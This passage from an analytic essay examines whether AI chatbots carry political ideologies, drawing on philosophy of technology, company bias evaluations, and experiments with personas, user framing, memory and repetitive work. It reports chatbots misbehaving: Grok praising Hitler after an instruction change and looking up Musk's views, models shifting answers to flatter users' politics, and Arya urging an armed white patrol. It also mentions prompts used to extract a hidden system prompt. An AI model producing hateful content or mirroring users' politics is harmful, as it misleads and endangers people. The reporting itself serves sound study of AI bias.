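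### How an object can carry a value

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed one account of how things embody values, first with Peter Kroes for ordinary objects and later for AI systems. On this account, an object embodies a value if its designers made it to promote that value and, because of that design, proper use does promote it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, discusses their example of a sea dike, which embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people from floods and it does protect them. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A pacemaker that fails because of bad design doesn't embody well-being, even if its designer intended it to promote well-being.

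Van de Poel distinguishes this *embodied value* from the intended value, which is what the designers aimed at, and the realised value, which is what use brings about. Suppose a developer tries to build a free-market chatbot. If the training fails and the chatbot recommends wealth taxes, the free-market outlook is only intended. If the training works, the chatbot embodies that outlook, even if most of its users are socialists practising for debates and the realised effect is better socialist campaigning.

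The distinction is meant to avoid what philosophers call the *wrong kind of reasons* problem. If someone promises you a vase, you have a reason to protect it, but the reason comes from the promise and not from the vase. A person who dislikes Elon Musk's politics may likewise have a reason to avoid Grok whatever it writes, but that reason is about Musk. A complaint about Grok itself has to rest on something in Grok. An intention that never affected the product doesn't qualify, and neither does a single unusual answer that a user worked hard to provoke.

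Van de Poel uses "value" for things that are actually good, so to apply his account to ideology in the descriptive sense, we have to replace "value" with "political outlook". We also have to distinguish embodying an outlook from holding one, since a dike can embody a value without having any opinions. Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that people embody values, because nobody designed them, and he doubts that AI systems have intentions. So "this chatbot is conservative" could be true on his account whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

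Van de Poel's account also separates the developer ground from the lineage ground. He thinks a system that picks up its values from its surroundings starts with no embodied values. A leaning that a model absorbed from web text, and that nobody intended, may be real, but it isn't an embodied value.

### Objections to the account

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that objects carry values. Heyndels says explicit defences of this position are hard to find and treats Pitt's as the clear exception. Pitt argues that values are what motivate people to act, and that nobody can find one in an object. He is responding to Langdon Winner's well-known claim, which historians dispute, that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them many Black New Yorkers. Pitt asks where the racism is in the blueprint, since the height of the bridge is just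 a number, like the depth of the roadbed. He could ask the same question about the billions of numbers in a language model.

Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to see, and that design documents often help us identify it. He also proposes a principle for finding values in the object itself. An object embodies a value if it has features that are necessary to perform well a function serving that value, and those features have no other reasonable justification. High bars that divide a city bench into separate seats might be an example, if their only real use is to stop homeless people from lying down.

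Miller's principle gives sensible results for chatbots. If a model discusses every massacre of the twentieth century except the one in Tiananmen Square, accuracy and helpfulness cannot explain the gap, so censorship is the likely purpose. A model that accepts the evidence for climate change may please the left, but accuracy is enough to justify its position.

Michael Klenk accepts that objects carry values but thinks van de Poel and Kroes explain this badly. Their account relies on designers' intentions, which are difficult to discover because many different aims could lead to the same design. It also seems to fix an object's values when someone designs it, although people often find new uses for old things. If a second manufacturer copied a product exactly but for different reasons, the two identical products could embody different values under their account.

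Klenk's alternative starts from *affordances*, the actions an object makes possible or easier for certain people in certain circumstances. An object embodies a value if we have reason to welcome or oppose what it enables. An assault rifle is bad because it makes killing easy, whatever its inventor intended. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) sides with Klenk.

A problem for this view is that objects can be used for too many different things. A capable language model, for example, can write a good speech for any party. Klenk can reply that affordances come in degrees, so we should ask whether a model makes one side's work easier than the other's. A user might need five attempts to get a decent essay against immigration and only one to get an essay in favour. We could test this without knowing anything about the developer.

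Van de Poel also has a partial answer to the complaint about change. He counts a new plan for using an object as a kind of redesign, so two copies of the same object can embody different values if people offer them for different purposes. Identical copies are a harder case for him. If two developers reached the same weights, one hoping for a socialist model and the other for a neutral one, it would be odd to warn users about only the first developer's model. Klenk's account is better suited to predicting what a chatbot will do, and van de Poel's to accusing a developer of putting politics into it.

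### What the developers have put on record

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have. By default, Claude should be even-handed on political and social topics, so that people across the political spectrum rightly see it as fair. Like most professionals who deal with the public, it should not volunteer political opinions. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Deployers may change these defaults within limits. For example, a company that runs debate practice can ask for one-sided arguments. Anthropic also considers it illegitimate to gain power by secretly building loyalties into an AI system.

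Anthropic's constitution is more than publicity, because the company uses it at several stages of training and Claude uses it to write training examples. There is also some outside evidence of its role. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Klenk's worry that nobody can infer a designer's intentions from the product therefore applies a little less to language models than to bridges. But outsiders needed Askell's confirmation, since a model can also invent a convincing document.

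In an interview for Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall objects that Anthropic's constitution doesn't protect anyone because Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes. This is a strong objection to the document as a safeguard, but the document can still be evidence of intention. For that purpose it only needs a date, because what matters is what the developer wanted when it trained the model in question.

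OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the 2025 version, which include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that users and deployers can override only by explicit instruction. In it, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

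Neither company claims that its models fully match its aims. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It adds that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, can't cover every situation, and may produce right answers for reasons that lead to wrong answers in other situations. Anthropic also warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Both companies therefore treat the aim and the behaviour as separate facts, which helps make the developer ground testable.

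The evidence of xAI's aims is less clear. Musk said in 2023 that he wanted an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible, and that December, after complaints that Grok leaned left, he promised to move it closer to political neutrality. In May 2025 xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. A month later, Musk attacked an answer in which Grok attributed more political violence to the right than to the left, and said he was working on the problem. This record could reflect an attempt to move Grok from the left to the centre or an attempt to make it agree with Musk, since either aim would lead to the same first steps.

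### What governments have asked for

China openly requires a political lean. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The phrase gives an engineer little guidance, since the official list of those values includes democracy, freedom and friendship. The accompanying bans are clearer, especially the one on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical document of February 2024 sets targets for refusals. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that the company thinks it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer.

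President Trump signed the US order on government purchases, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It calls for both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that companies still didn't know how to comply. Russell Vought's guidance followed on 11 December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance relies heavily on documents that vendors supply, such as usage policies and summaries of how they built the model. These documents are better evidence of what a developer intended than of how its model behaves.

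### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published neutrality tests within four months of the order. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that the timing of OpenAI's test may not be a coincidence. Federal contracts are an obvious incentive, but Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, before the order.

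For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published on 9 October, researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. One question about the US–Mexico border neutrally asks about its role in security and the economy, while another calls border policy racist and a third describes an invasion. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

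- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of its earlier models. The worst score for an earlier model was 0.138, so the improvement is at most about 0.04 on the full scale. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, and this result bears most directly on whether the models lean politically.

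OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1 per cent of the political responses could show bias, which is still a low rate but a hundred times the headline figure.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures how ChatGPT behaves in conversation. The first objection seems unfair, because the five faults amount to a working definition. The second matters more here, because a chatbot that eagerly agreed with socialists and nationalists alike would score badly on OpenAI's test even though it had no political lean.

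Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) uses pairs of opposed requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policies and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. Anthropic's researchers gave six models 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would do badly.

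| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Two rivals scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic released the test for others to run, both of which count in its favour. But the comparison with GPT-5 is less fair than it looks, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that such prompts can make a considerable difference.

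Using one of the tested models as the judge is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human judges in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. This shows that the judgements are consistent, but two models with similar training could make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

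A more basic limit of the paired design is that most of its requests name a side. The models in Röttger and colleagues' IssueBench study mostly dropped their usual lean when a request did so. A model could therefore write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one whenever the user left the choice open. Anthropic did include some questions that ask for the model's opinion, but a high average could hide a lean on those. The test is good evidence that Claude's single answers about American politics serve users of both parties about equally well, but much weaker evidence about where Claude stands by default.

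Self-testing also lets a company choose the definition it has trained for. Anthropic's scoring closely follows its own list of ideal behaviours, and since early 2024 the company has rewarded Claude during training for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. OpenAI used model answers written to its own standards to refine its judge. Tests like these can show whether a model meets its developer's standard, but not whether that standard is the right one. Outside tests sometimes give different results, as the Washington Post's did for a newer OpenAI model.

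In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which checks as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model ignores, but a few examples per rule are not enough to measure a political lean.

### Grok in July 2025

The effects of a developer's intentions are usually hard to separate from those of everything else that changes in a new model. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for its Grok account on X several times in ten days, and the results were public, so we can look at the effect of the instructions more or less on their own.

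| Date | What xAI changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Published prompt tells Grok to assume that opinions from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Reporters and users notice a change in tone |
| Late on 7 July | A separate update tells the account not to fear offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it is answering | On 8 July Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
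| 8 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line and suspends the account's written replies | The posts stop |
| 15 July | New instructions tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | xAI says this is to stop Grok looking up Musk's opinions |

xAI apologised on 12 July. It said that the update of 7 July had been active for 16 hours and had not touched the underlying model. Its engineers had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and blamed the ones about offending people and matching the tone of posts. If that is right, a few sentences took the same weights from ordinary answers to praise for Hitler and back within a day.

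This is better causal evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though xAI was investigating itself. Two sets of changes came within two days of each other, and once the first offensive posts had spread, many users tried to provoke more. The lines xAI blamed differed from the ones reporters had found in the published prompt, so anyone who judged xAI's intentions by that prompt alone had an incomplete record.

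On van de Poel's account, Grok briefly embodied irreverence, because xAI asked for it and Grok displayed it. Grok also praised Hitler, but no available evidence shows that anyone wanted it to. This doesn't excuse xAI, since an instruction to copy the tone of posts on X has fairly predictable results. The record supports the accusation that xAI carelessly built a chatbot that posted Nazi material, which is different from the accusation that xAI built a Nazi chatbot.

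The effect on ordinary political questions was less dramatic. The New York Times later asked Grok a standard set of them and found that, by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half, especially on government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so if xAI wanted a general shift to the right, it only partly succeeded.

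The last change in the table was a response to how the new Grok 4 handled controversial subjects. When users asked what it thought about one, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for the company's view. If that explanation is correct, Grok was leaning towards its owner's views without anyone having designed it to, and it would have followed those views however they changed. The searches would then not prove that Musk had built his politics into Grok, though a critic might read them that way.

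### Sorting the cases

A developer may or may not intend a lean, and the model may or may not show it. That gives four combinations.

| | The model shows the lean | The model does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer intended it** | Chinese chatbots that avoid or follow the official line on censored subjects | Chatbots marketed as conservative that mostly gave left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
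| **The developer did not intend it** | ChatGPT's left-leaning short answers in the same test | Gemini's two-sided answers in the same test |

Only the top left cell contains candidates for an embodied political outlook, and a lean there qualifies only if the design caused it. A flattering answer about China's political system could come from the design or from state media in the pretraining data, the cause that Waight and colleagues demonstrated in Llama. Refusals, such as those of DeepSeek's R1, are easier to attribute to the design, because the 2023 rules call for them and web text seldom teaches a model to decline a question.

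The conservative chatbots in the top right cell were meant to be right-wing, if their marketing reflects what their developers tried to do, but they lack the matching disposition. The developers' intent alone doesn't make them right-wing, just as being designed to save lives doesn't mean the faulty pacemaker does so.

In the bottom left cell, the model has a disposition that isn't an embodied value. Hall describes another example in his interview with Gilson. His team asked models to recommend a party to Japanese voters, and every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party to those with left-of-centre views. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI systems from reading their sites, while the Communist Party's newspaper had left its large archive open. Probably no developer wanted this result, and it might disappear if a few newspapers changed their settings.

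Van de Poel discusses a similar problem with recommendation systems that trap people in like-minded circles although nobody designed them to. He doesn't think these systems embody closed-mindedness, but he argues that designers who know about the effect have a duty to correct it, and that if they don't, the product fails to embody the values it should. This seems right for developers who find a lean and are struggling to remove it, but too lenient for developers who could easily remove it and decide to keep it because they like the result. Keeping it is then a design choice, which internal emails or test records could reveal.

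Gemini's answers, in the bottom right cell, are balanced. If Gemini presents both sides because Google trained it to, then it embodies even-handedness, which some critics regard as a political outlook too.

### Is neutrality an ideology?

Those who think even-handedness is itself ideological can point to the decisions that any neutral policy requires. Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide where consensus exists and among whom. Same-sex marriage, for example, is much less controversial in Sweden than in Uganda. Anthropic's reasons for being even-handed are also political, since it wants users to reach conclusions by their own reasoning, which is a liberal ideal. A religious traditionalist might think instead that a good adviser should lead people towards the truth. Anthropic concedes in Claude's constitution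 that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions, and says it aims for judgements that a wide range of people can be comfortable with.

Even the most widely shared starting points involve a choice. The University of Oxford (2026) notes that the 2023 version of Claude's constitution referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights", although it covers some of the same ground, such as privacy and equal treatment. Governments have to choose too. The US order's example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a cause of the American left, and a left-wing president's order would presumably have used a different example.

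The researcher Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, makes a different argument against neutrality. He says researchers who treat a left-leaning tendency as a fault are arguing against AI alignment itself, because they encourage developers to violate the principles of being helpful, honest and harmless. His argument works best where one side has its facts wrong. It is much weaker on abortion, where both sides believe they are preventing serious harm, so the principle of harmlessness favours neither side until someone decides whose harm counts.

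A discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* on the forum LessWrong calls presenting "both sides" well-intentioned but crude, and proposes a middle course of making models very aware of the difference between facts and values. This would stop a model from inventing a second side to the vaccine debate. It would help less with a question like whether a policy is racist, because people disagree partly about what "racist" means.

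Defenders of neutrality can accept most of these points and still deny that neutrality is an ideology. A football referee enforces rules that somebody chose, and some styles of play do better under them, but we don't say the referee supports a team. Neutrality also comes in degrees. A standard that isn't perfectly neutral may still be neutral enough for the people it is meant to serve, as Google's models were for the average American reader in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study.

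Converse's idea of constraint gives the defenders their best argument. If we know that someone is a socialist, we can guess her views on rent, railways and inheritance. A model's commitment to even-handedness lets us predict how it will answer questions about all three, but not which side it will take. That commitment is a political value that a developer can build into a product, but by itself it is too thin to be an ideology in the descriptive sense. It might still be one in the critical sense if treating both sides equally helped keep an unjust arrangement in place. A critic would have to show that effect in a particular case, such as a dispute in which one side already controls most of what people read.

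We can test how thin the commitment is. Most paired requests concern disputes within liberal democracy, such as how much to tax or how many immigrants to admit. A harder set would ask for the best case for and against an official state religion, or for and against replacing elections with rule by experts. If a model argued both sides equally well, its neutrality would be close to purely procedural. If it consistently wrote freely for the liberal side but hedged or refused on the other, we could predict its positions, and it would have the ideology its critics suspected.

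## Effects of the deployer, the user and the working conditions

According to the deployer ground, a model has the politics of its deployer. This claim could rest on the deployer's identity or on the deployer's actions, but only actions can change what the model writes. A deployer can write a system prompt, choose the sources that the model searches, store facts about users or train the model further. If a socialist magazine and a nationalist one offered the same model with the same settings, their readers would get the same range of answers to the same questions.

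A conservative deployer does not guarantee a conservative chatbot. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, relies on Perplexity's search product, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources, which were a handful of conservative outlets. The chatbot's answers were still liberal on both axes of the Political Compass Test, and a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as "outsider left". This is a poor test of how far partisan sources can shift a model, because many of the sources had little to do with the question.

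### Giving the model a character

A deployer can influence a model most directly by telling it whom to play. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most characters landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but the larger models spread them more widely. Llama 3.1 70B's characters covered 49 per cent of the map, compared with 14 per cent for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

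Bernardelle and colleagues then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows how far the average score moved on each 20-point axis. Negative numbers are shifts to the left or towards the libertarian end.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
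|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label usually had the larger effect, but the models started in the opposite quadrant and so had further to move. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that they adopt right-wing politics more readily. Qwen 2.5 7B and two of the other three small models moved right on economics when given the left-libertarian label. They may have interpreted "libertarian" in its American, free-market sense.

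Characters shifted the answers even without an added label. Those connected with business gave more right-wing economic answers than average, and those connected with history gave more left-wing ones. Some descriptions already contained political hints, so occupation may not fully explain the shift. Still, a deployer who asks for a friendly business adviser may also change the economic opinions the model expresses.

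Models look much less adaptable in other tests. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts telling the models to take a left-wing or right-wing position changed most models' answers very little. Including four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message had a larger effect, mainly on answers about economics.

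Some of that effect probably wasn't political. When Bianchi and colleagues reworded the test questions so that "yes" meant the opposite, most models shifted in the wrong direction. One explanation is that the examples had changed how likely the models were to answer yes to certain kinds of question. Bianchi and colleagues suspect instead that the training data included similar questionnaires. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano didn't shift in the wrong direction, and they also adapted in all six languages of a final test that mixed both forms of question.

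In English, Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in that final test, but in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment, the right-authoritarian label moved the same model by 5.20 points on economics and 6.87 on social questions. The model seems to respond much more to an instruction to play a character than to a few sample answers. A single measure of a model's adaptability would not show this difference.

### Answers that follow the user

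The user's words, which the deployer doesn't choose, can also change a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They call it *ideological mimicry* when a model shifts towards the political position conveyed in the user's message.

One experiment used two versions of each question that differed in vocabulary, for instance "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the vocabulary moved open models to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9 per cent of the pairs, and closed models in 4.2 per cent. Such terms aren't exact synonyms, so some of the shift may be a reasonable response to a different description.

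Another experiment kept the question the same but put a short biography of the user before it. The researchers invented 2,700 users who differed in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology was the strongest predictor of the answer in all eight models analysed. It explained between 10 and 37 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for the other factors, while no other attribute explained more than 2 per cent. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

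The models moved more easily towards the liberal side here, the reverse of what happened when they played characters. Compared with a neutral survey question, wording and assumptions that favoured the roughly liberal side, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call "pro", shifted answers by 0.74 points. Those that favoured the other side shifted them by 0.23. The difference from the character results may arise because playing a character and responding to a user are different tasks. A left-leaning model has to change its answers more to play a conservative, but it may agree more readily with a user whose assumptions it already shares. The neutral and slanted questions also differed in ways other than slant, which could explain part of the gap between the two shifts.

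Few people begin a chat by stating their age, race and ideology, so it is more realistic to test people's own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each asked their own account the same election questions, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two judge models then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which ones had used memory.

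ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers given under the same setting. Memory added a further difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, both with memory on.

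In these preliminary figures, memory seems to have a small effect on average, but it could still change some answers a lot. A difference of 0.1 points could come from a slight change in every answer, or from a three-point change in one answer out of thirty. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer was rated −3. The audit may also miss some personalisation, because a model often has access to a user's name and rough location even when memory is off.

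The audit used single questions, whereas a long conversation gives a user more chances to shift a model. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) put a series of antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant prompts to ten chatbots and scored each response from 1 to 5 for its risk of encouraging extremism. The average for the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that in the same tests, after ten exchanges about the harm that feminism supposedly does to men, the companion chatbot Nomi wrote that it would "no longer defend feminism".

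If an AI system's political lean changes with the user, it cannot simply be the deployer's politics. In the Princeton audit, OpenAI offered everyone the same product, yet its memory feature moved answers towards the Democrats for one group of users and towards the Republicans for another. OpenAI is responsible for building the feature, but the direction of the shift came from the users.

### Repetitive work and rejected drafts

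A deployer can also shift a model's political answers without mentioning politics. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They then varied four conditions:

- **Work:** the manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
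- **Pay:** the four workers received equal credits, or unequal ones based on performance, a coin toss or favouritism towards a system operated by a human.
- **Manner:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** the model either heard nothing about consequences, or learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards, each model rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. The repeated rejections shifted all three models' ratings towards doubting the legitimacy of the system they worked in, with the largest change in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference, although one might expect an arbitrary pay gap to cause more complaint than a tedious task.

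The average shift was only 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as medium to large. A small shift can still amount to a large effect in standard deviations when a model's answers vary little from session to session. Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not.

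The title's "overwork" only loosely describes what the models went through. Repeated rejection makes a session longer and more tedious, and rejection without a reason is also unfair. To separate these effects, researchers could run equally long sessions in which the manager either accepts every draft and assigns another, or rejects each one with a useful explanation. If the political shift disappeared in these sessions, neither length nor repetition would be the cause.

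The shift could outlast a session, because many agents keep notes for later use. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked models to write a short note to a future instance of themselves. The notes were mostly about working conditions and rarely about politics. New sessions then began with these notes and an easy version of the task. On average, models given notes from the repetitive sessions still expressed more discontent than models given notes from the easy sessions. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

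Hall, Imas and Nguyen don't claim that the models have genuine political attitudes. They accept that a model may be playing the sort of person who does thankless work, since many such people complain about their jobs in its training text. Some of the models' writing also showed that they suspected a test. The researchers reply that a role can still matter if the agent playing it decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants. That is reasonable, but they measured only what the models said in surveys and short pieces of writing, so their results don't show whether a discontented agent would approve more claims.

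This experiment is the clearest case against judging a model by its deployer's identity. If a company whose owners firmly support free markets gave its agents dull work and arbitrary rejections, the agents' answers would probably move slightly to the left, even though the owners didn't want the shift or share the views.

### Dividing a lean between model and context

To decide whether a lean comes from the model or from its surroundings, researchers can test several models in the same contexts. Suppose they compare Tern with Heron, another invented model. They run each model in three contexts: with a trade union's system prompt, with no political instructions, and with the campaign group's system prompt. They then score the average answer in each context from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

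| Model | Union's prompt | No political instructions | Campaign group's prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | −5 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Heron | −1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Average | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

The six scores average zero, so their total variation is the sum of their squares, which is 46. This total has three parts.

*Model.* Tern's average is one point to the left of the overall average and Heron's is one point to the right. Each of the six scores therefore includes a model effect of one point, and the squares of these effects add up to 6.

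*Context.* The union's prompt moves the average three points left, and the campaign group's moves it three points right. Two models received each prompt, so the squared shifts add up to 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 36.

Without an interaction, the two effects would add up, and Tern would score −1 − 3 = −4 with the union's prompt. It scores −5 because it follows political instructions more closely than Heron does. Four of the six scores differ from the sum of the effects by one point, so the squared differences add up to 4.

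Context accounts for 78 per cent of the variation, the model for 13 per cent and the interaction between the two for 9 per cent. With the campaign group's prompt, a user couldn't tell the two models apart.

These percentages depend heavily on the contexts the researchers choose. Suppose they replaced the two partisan prompts with slight rewordings that move each model by only 0.1 points. Tern would score −1.1, −1 and −0.9, and Heron would score 0.9, 1 and 1.1. Differences between the models would account for more than 99 per cent of the variation, although neither model has changed. This is why Sakhawat and colleagues, who changed only a short lead-in, could attribute nearly all the variation in economic scores to differences between models. With partisan characters like those Bernardelle and colleagues used, context would have accounted for much more of the variation.

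A percentage alone therefore can't show whose lean it is. A better method is to change one thing at a time and see whether the lean remains.

| The lean belongs to | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| The model | The same weights lean the same way under a stated range of other deployers' settings |
| The deployed product | Most users meet the lean under this deployer's settings, but it disappears when another deployer's settings replace them |
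| The conversation | The lean appears for some users and not others, depending on what they have said |

By this standard, the rightward lean on the campaign group's website belongs to the product and not to Tern's weights. Tern's mild leftward lean belongs to the model only if we leave right-wing instructions out of the range. That lean is real but limited, like a person's habit of speaking quietly unless asked to speak up. The discontent that Hall, Imas and Nguyen found starts in a conversation, but it could become part of a product if the deployer lets agents pass on their notes. Deleting the notes should then remove it.

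How closely a model follows political instructions is also a property of its weights. Tern follows instructions from both the union and the campaign group more closely than Heron does. A voter might reasonably worry about that, but it isn't a lean to the left or the right.

Further training, unlike a prompt, changes the model's weights. A deployer who trains a model on partisan answers has partly become its developer, and the resulting lean may be present wherever the new weights are used. For a chatbot with openly declared politics, it therefore matters whether the deployer used a prompt or further training.

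### Gab's Arya

Gab, a far-right social network, offers a chatbot called Arya. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, had called on fellow Christians to join an AI "arms race". Thalen reported in the Daily Dot that Torba complained that every existing system had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Gab describes Arya as built with Christian values and conservative principles. The deployer's identity and aim are both clear in this case.

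FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, notes that there is no public information on how Gab trained or tuned Arya. Soon after the launch, prompts designed to expose Arya's hidden instructions produced a list of beliefs it was to hold, including that climate change is a scam and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated. Models can invent such lists, but this one suggests that Gab relied at least partly on a system prompt to shape Arya's views.

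Brookings tested the paid version of Arya in late 2025, and the results fit Gab's aim. Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass Test, and Pew's quiz placed it in its furthest-right group. Most of the other chatbots refused to rate the parties out of 100 or gave both 50, but Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

Arya was also inconsistent, varying its answers to 42.5 per cent of the 80 questions that Brookings asked it three times each. It sometimes scrambled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Brookings attributes the conservative answers to further training but did not inspect the model. The scrambled words might be a sign of clumsy training, though they could have other causes.

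Dukić and colleagues found a much steadier pattern when they tested Arya with extremist prompts. They rated 162 of its 180 responses as high-risk, compared with about one in 30 for the mainstream chatbots. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that, in a conversation about crime by migrants, Arya advised the user to buy guns and form "a patrol group of trusted White men". Dukić and colleagues conclude that the system's design mattered more than the user's prompts. But they compared finished products, so "design" includes both the model's weights and any instructions from Gab, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

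The Washington Post's test in June 2026 produced very different results. Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, 3 per cent contained only right-leaning ones and 47 per cent contained both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Schaul explains that the Post accessed the models through a programming interface and supplied its own system prompt, which set the length and style of the answers and contained nothing about politics.

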